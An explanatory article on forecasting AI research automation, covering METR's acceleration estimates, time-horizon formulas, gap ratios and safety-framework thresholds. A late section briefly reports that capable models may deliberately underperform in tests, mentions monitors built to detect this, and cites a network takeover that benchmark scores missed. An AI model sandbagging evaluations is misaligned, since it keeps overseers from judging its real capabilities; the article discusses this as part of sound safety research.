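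Unreleased models are the main evidence against a jump with no lasting change in pace. With only public models, a reader could see one step up at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend. They raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. (A system card is a developer's public report on a new model.)

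The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, by dprkay's count, mentioned hiring as a major factor, and a third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

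Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend, but they have to rely on METR's account of much of the rest, including its reasons for attributing the acceleration mainly to AI. METR's staff did not all agree on the central estimate, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

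The assessment applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings carry over to more complex work.

Google reached a different conclusion about its own research. Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some components but that people remained involved. The companies may differ in how much AI speeds up their research, or "significant" may mean an acceleration above the 1.3 that METR considers possible for Anthropic.

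### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than a factor of two, Cotra argues, because their work is only one of the inputs. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let *s* be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Doubling the total then requires algorithmic progress to be *k* times as fast:

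$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

*k* is 3 if *s* is a half, and 2.5 if *s* is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so making labour *u* times as fast makes algorithmic progress only √*u* times as fast. Making algorithmic progress *k* times as fast, where *k* is 2 to 3, therefore requires a labour speed-up of *k*², or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when progress is faster.

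Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's result is very uncertain, as she says, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Surveys often mix up speed and value, and METR (2026) tried to separate them in its own survey. If an agent takes 20 minutes to make a set of charts that would take a person eight hours, the researcher is 24 times faster at that task. But if the researcher would never have spent a day on the charts, the gain in value is small. Self-reports of speed can also be wrong. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

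Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised an earlier staff survey in the Mythos system card for this kind of vagueness. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects, among other things, that readers could not tell what staff were asked or how long they spent answering.

Code output is easier to count, but it is still hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view rather than METR's, concludes that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. This conclusion assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before.

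The assumption is doubtful. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work that every project needs. Even if coding took no time, they could complete only twice as many projects. Eight times as much code would then mean longer code or less thought behind each project, unless agents had also sped up the other work. A reader of Kwa's analysis commented that a team might similarly test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

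### Why faster research is not autonomous research

Agents can speed up a researcher's work greatly even if they can't run a project alone. If a researcher really is 12 times faster with agents, work that used to fill an eight-hour day now takes 40 minutes. The researcher may spend those 40 minutes choosing the experiment, noticing that a result makes no sense and deciding what to try next, and the agents' work might be worth little without that input.

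By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices, and by November some spent up to $23,000. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

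Agents with short internal horizons can still produce this kind of speed-up, because a researcher can run several at once, correct those that go wrong and discard failed attempts. Even agents that succeed on 46% of tasks of two to four hours can save a lot of time if checking takes a few minutes.

Conversely, an agent might complete a whole research project alone and still add little speed if the project then waits weeks for computing power. Forecasters therefore need separate evidence for speed and autonomy. METR found that AI was mainly helping people do research at Anthropic, but staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

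### How Anthropic judges automation without a decisive test

AI companies could once cite low scores on research tasks as evidence that a model was far from automating research, but they can't do so when models solve nearly all the tasks. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong post, quotes a criticism of an Anthropic system card that reported that all of its AI research tests were close to saturation. The card also reported that heavy users' median self-reported productivity gain was twofold.

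Anthropic now relies on a mix of evidence. The evidence for its February 2026 risk report included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and said the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

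The company's current safety policy addresses that last objection with a threshold based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, for a model to cross it, overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs.

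In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. System cards have since reported a rising pace. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 in late September and about 1.7 in a later card.

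Because the estimates are uncertain and so close to the threshold, deciding whether a model has crossed it requires judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Because the threshold concerns pace, a company could cross it while its researchers still choose every experiment.

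## Turning a trend line into a dated claim about autonomy

A forecaster can use a short formula to calculate a date from a benchmark horizon, a range of doubling times and an estimate of the gap ratio. Published forecasts differ mostly in their inputs, but some forecasters reject the idea that reaching any particular horizon would amount to automation.

### The procedure

1. Name a real task and who decides whether the agent has finished it.
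2. Choose the success rate that the task needs.
3. Find the best benchmark horizon at that success rate.
4. Divide it by a gap ratio to estimate the horizon on real work.
5. Project that horizon forward with several doubling times.
6. Write down a result that would show the forecast to be wrong, and when to look for it.

METR points out that "an agent with a three-year horizon" could mean two things. The agent might replace someone who gets normal feedback from a manager for three years, or someone who works entirely alone for that long. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so results on them don't show which meaning applies.

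The kind of task matters as much as its length. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. The same agent's horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the randomly selected ones.

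For a worked example, take this claim: researchers at an AI company give an agent projects that would each take one of their own engineers a 40-hour week, and they accept 80% of the results without having stepped in. The number of months until it comes true is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{L\,G}{H_0}$$

*L* is the length of the real task, *G* is the gap ratio, *H*₀ is today's benchmark horizon at the chosen success rate and *D* is the doubling time. The agent should manage the real task once its benchmark horizon reaches *LG*.

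METR's November 2026 result implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours, so 6.25 hours is a reasonable starting value. Estimates of the gap ratio run from Redwood Research's 2 or 3 to the 33 that Naam calculated for OpenAI, and 10 is near the middle on a logarithmic scale. With a ratio of 10, the agent needs a benchmark horizon of 400 hours, which is 64 times the starting value, or six doublings. At five months per doubling, it would reach that horizon in 30 months, in May 2029.

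### What a gap ratio costs in time

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gap ratio adds its own separate delay of *D* log₂ *G* to the forecast:

| Gap ratio | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 35 months |

At the recent pace, a 33-fold gap amounts to a year and a half of progress, so it does not by itself refute the benchmark trend. The large ratio between Redwood Research's estimate and Naam's amounts to about a year.

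This holds only if horizons on real work double as often as benchmark horizons. Suppose benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every six months. The ratio between them then grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6 − 12/6), or 2.5, each year, so a ratio of 33 becomes 83 after one year and about 210 after two. Because there is no fixed delay to add, the forecaster has to start from the real-work horizon and use its own doubling time instead of the benchmark trend. In the worked example, six doublings at six months each give November 2029.

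The available data don't determine that doubling time. OpenAI's implied 80% horizon rose from 13 minutes to 16 between March and October, which implies a doubling time of 23 months. At that pace, six doublings would take more than 11 years. But a three-point change in one success rate would have raised the October figure to 28 minutes. The doubling time would then be 6.3 months, and six doublings would take just over three years. So Naam has good reason to say the gap has widened, but a forecast that relies on its exact rate of growth could easily be wrong by eight years.

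### Which input moves the date most

The next table changes one input of the worked example at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Earliest date | Latest date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% to 95% | April 2028 | August 2030 | 28 months |
| Length of the real task | 8 to 167 hours | June 2028 | March 2030 | 22 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | September 2028 | May 2030 | 20 months |
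| Gap ratio | 3 to 33 | August 2028 | February 2030 | 17 months |
| Benchmark horizon at 80% | 10 to 4 hours | February 2029 | August 2029 | 7 months |

The success rate and the length of the task affect the date most, and both are choices about what to claim. Two people who agree on all the evidence can publish dates more than two years apart because one uses "autonomous" to mean "usually works" and the other uses it to mean "safe to leave alone". The 95% figure is also the least reliable in the table, because it extrapolates METR's fitted curve well beyond the success rates that METR trusts.

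The doubling time affects the forecast date more than any other quantity a forecaster has to estimate, and its effect grows with the number of doublings still to go. The starting horizon affects the date least, although it gets most of the attention whenever METR measures a new model. The shortest doubling time and the smallest gap give a date of March 2028, while the longest doubling time and the largest gap give May 2031.

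### Saying what would prove it wrong

A range of more than three years is of little use if nobody can tell which end is right until three years have passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI. It credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says the prediction should have been more precise and accompanied by intermediate predictions. It then proposes its own definition and puts the chance that Anthropic is right at around 6%.

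The formula also gives intermediate predictions. In the worked example, today's real-work horizon at 80% is 6.25 hours divided by 10, or about 38 minutes. The prediction for November 2027 is 3.3 hours in the central case, 21 hours in the fastest, and 37 minutes in the slowest. These are far enough apart that even a rough measurement could distinguish between them.

The company could draw 50 tasks at random from those that take its engineers about 3.3 hours and let an agent try each one. The central case predicts about 40 successes. If that forecast were right, 33 or fewer successes would occur less than 2% of the time, so a result that low would mean the forecast was too optimistic. The company has to choose the tasks before it sees the results and decide how to count unclear cases, because otherwise it could explain away almost any outcome.

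The AI Futures Project checked the numerical predictions in its AI 2027 scenario by calculating how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026, it put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted one, and by July it had raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place in 2027. The estimate depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

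### How forecasters choose the threshold

AI 2027 is the best-known forecast built on time horizons. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes METR's time-horizon measure as the main input to AI 2027's timelines, and objects that such forecasts have been much more successful at spreading confidence than at reducing ignorance. Naam's figures support part of this objection. At 80% success, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's.

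The same group's later work, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts when coding will be fully automated, a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast date is about three to five years later than in the group's earlier model, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

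Using time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive requires an assumption about how long a horizon it needs, because no experiment has established this. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimates of the required 80% horizon from three years to one and of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

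A simple exponential calculation shows how much each change contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. At 2,000 working hours per year, a three-year horizon was 12.3 doublings away and a one-year horizon was 10.7. Lowering the requirement from three years to one brings the forecast forward by about 9 months, and the faster doubling by another 16. Even with both changes, the calculation gives September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The remaining gap comes from the model's assumptions that AI speeds up its own development and that later doublings can come faster than earlier ones.

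That last assumption is the weak point. The model has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. METR found that changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, because the effect compounds. If 12 doublings remain and the first takes four months, a constant pace needs 48 months. The total falls to 29 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and rises to 86 if each takes 10% more. Past horizons can't yet show which of these is right, and the difference matters more the further away the threshold is.

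A nearer threshold makes the forecast less sensitive to all this. Cotra's suggested threshold of 80-hour tasks is 4.6 doublings closer than a one-year threshold, so the trend would reach it 17 months sooner with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 32 months sooner with one of seven months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead sets the threshold at models being more reliable than METR's human testers on tasks of every length, and forecasts this for around 2026 or 2027. Both thresholds give early dates partly because they are easier to meet.

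### A model without horizons

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves time horizons out because of that sensitivity. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{N}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln CS - \ln E)\big)$$

*S* is the efficiency of the best algorithms, *C* is computing power, *N* is the number of human researchers and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

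In the second equation, *f* rises along an S-curve as the product of computing power and efficiency grows. *E* is the level of that product at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how steeply automation rises with capability. METR guesses that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in the product. It assumes that at the start of 2026 efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so their product was growing 13-fold a year. If that pace continued, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years with the low guess and 7.5 years with the high one. In the full model, automation speeds research up, while harder problems and slower growth in computing power slow it down.

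The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. A slower rise in automation and faster-growing difficulty delay it most. METR thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That seems too confident, because METR itself describes the model's inputs as basically educated guesses. Backtesting the model is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

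Leaving out horizons only moves the problem of real work into *v*, which describes how gains in capability turn into automation of actual tasks. One of METR's suggestions for estimating *v* is to use time horizons corrected for the difference between benchmarks and reality, and that correction is the gap ratio again. The 99% automation milestone is also about speed more than autonomy, because people still do the last 1% of tasks and everything else has to wait for them.

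### The November forecasts

By November 2026, the AI Futures Project was relying mainly on evidence about the pace of research. Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then used several methods to forecast when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date |
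|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

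Nearly all the methods rely on data from one company, much of it redacted or self-reported, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date deserves the least weight. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance by November. Keeping only the simulations that match the speed-up means relying on a small fraction of the runs from a model under which the new evidence was unlikely. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, pushed the date later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

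Still, these forecasts start from observed effects on research, so they don't require guessing how long a horizon is long enough. If METR's estimate of the speed-up is right, they are better evidence about AI research than a horizon threshold. They provide much less evidence about other kinds of work.

### Whether any horizon implies automation

When the best agents had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, since most take less than an hour to write. It thinks that people underuse AI to some extent, but that the main reasons are the differences between kinds of task, the need for reliability and the context that ordinary work depends on.

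OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. Price should roughly follow the hours a job takes, so success should fall as price rises. METR cites this result in a note on the limits of its own method but does not explain it there. A forecaster should therefore check that success falls with length on the work in question before applying the formula to it.

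A longer horizon also may not save a proportionate amount of human labour. METR points out that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. If ten interventions of 6 minutes become five of 15, the person spends 75 minutes instead of 60.

People who take time horizons seriously can still expect a long delay between reaching a threshold and full automation. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought it unlikely that agents would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks by the start of 2028, and that even if they did, full automation of AI research would probably not follow in the period he was considering. One-month tasks now look closer than he expected. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 6.25 hours would reach a working month of 167 hours in April 2028. It is still unclear how soon full automation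 would follow.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces part of their disagreement with AI 2027 to whether a company could develop human-level AI in an "ivory tower", without learning from use in the outside world. If that isn't possible, automating a laboratory's research would not soon lead to automating everything else.

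Their view is compatible with an early date for the worked example. An agent could complete 80% of week-long projects at one AI company in 2029 even if hospitals, courts and factories took another 20 years to reorganise around such agents. The two camps disagree about the next inference, from automated AI research to AI that can do almost any job. Time horizons measured on software can't resolve that disagreement.

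### Low scores and high scores

Safety decisions often depend on whether a model can do something dangerous now, and showing that it can't is a weaker conclusion than predicting when it will. If a benchmark is easier than the real task and tests a skill the task requires, an agent that can do the task should also pass the benchmark. Failing the benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can't do the task than passing is that it can, since many agents can do only the easier version.

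Suppose an agent capable of the real task passes the benchmark 95% of the time and an incapable one passes half the time. A tester who initially considers the two equally likely should put the chance that the agent is capable at 66% after a pass and 9% after a failure.

Poor elicitation makes a failure weaker evidence that an agent is incapable. If a tight token limit or an unsuitable scaffold means that a capable agent passes only 60% of the time and an incapable one 30%, an agent that fails still has a 36% chance of being capable. On the simulated network The Last Ones, for example, a failure with 10 million tokens was little evidence of what a model could do with more.

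A model can also do badly on purpose, and more tokens and better tools won't fix the resulting low score. METR warns that capable models may "moderate their performance" in tests, and has improved the automated monitors that look for deliberate underperformance.

The rule also fails when the real task can be done another way. GPT-6 Astra scored low on Irregular's hard challenges, but a forecast that used that score to rule out a takeover of the Zero Energy network would have been badly wrong.

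### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Because safeguards take time to build, a company's safety framework needs a warning level below the dangerous level of ability, and the doubling time determines how far below. If a company tests its models every four months and needs six months to build safeguards, they may not be ready until ten months after a model crosses the warning level. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow almost sevenfold in that time, so the warning level should be no more than about a seventh of the dangerous horizon.

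The warning level needs a further margin for elicitation. Based on the AI Security Institute's hacking horizons, a company that tests with 2.5 million tokens when attackers can use 50 million would need to divide the warning level by seven again, to about a fiftieth of the dangerous level. Most new models would then trigger the warning, so testing with a larger token budget is the cheaper remedy.

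A warning level on a benchmark stops working once every new model passes it. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, avoids that problem, but whether it is met depends on the baseline. The policy that Cotra describes uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's estimate of 1.9 uses the average pace before the speed-up. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, the ratio under the policy would be about 1.6.
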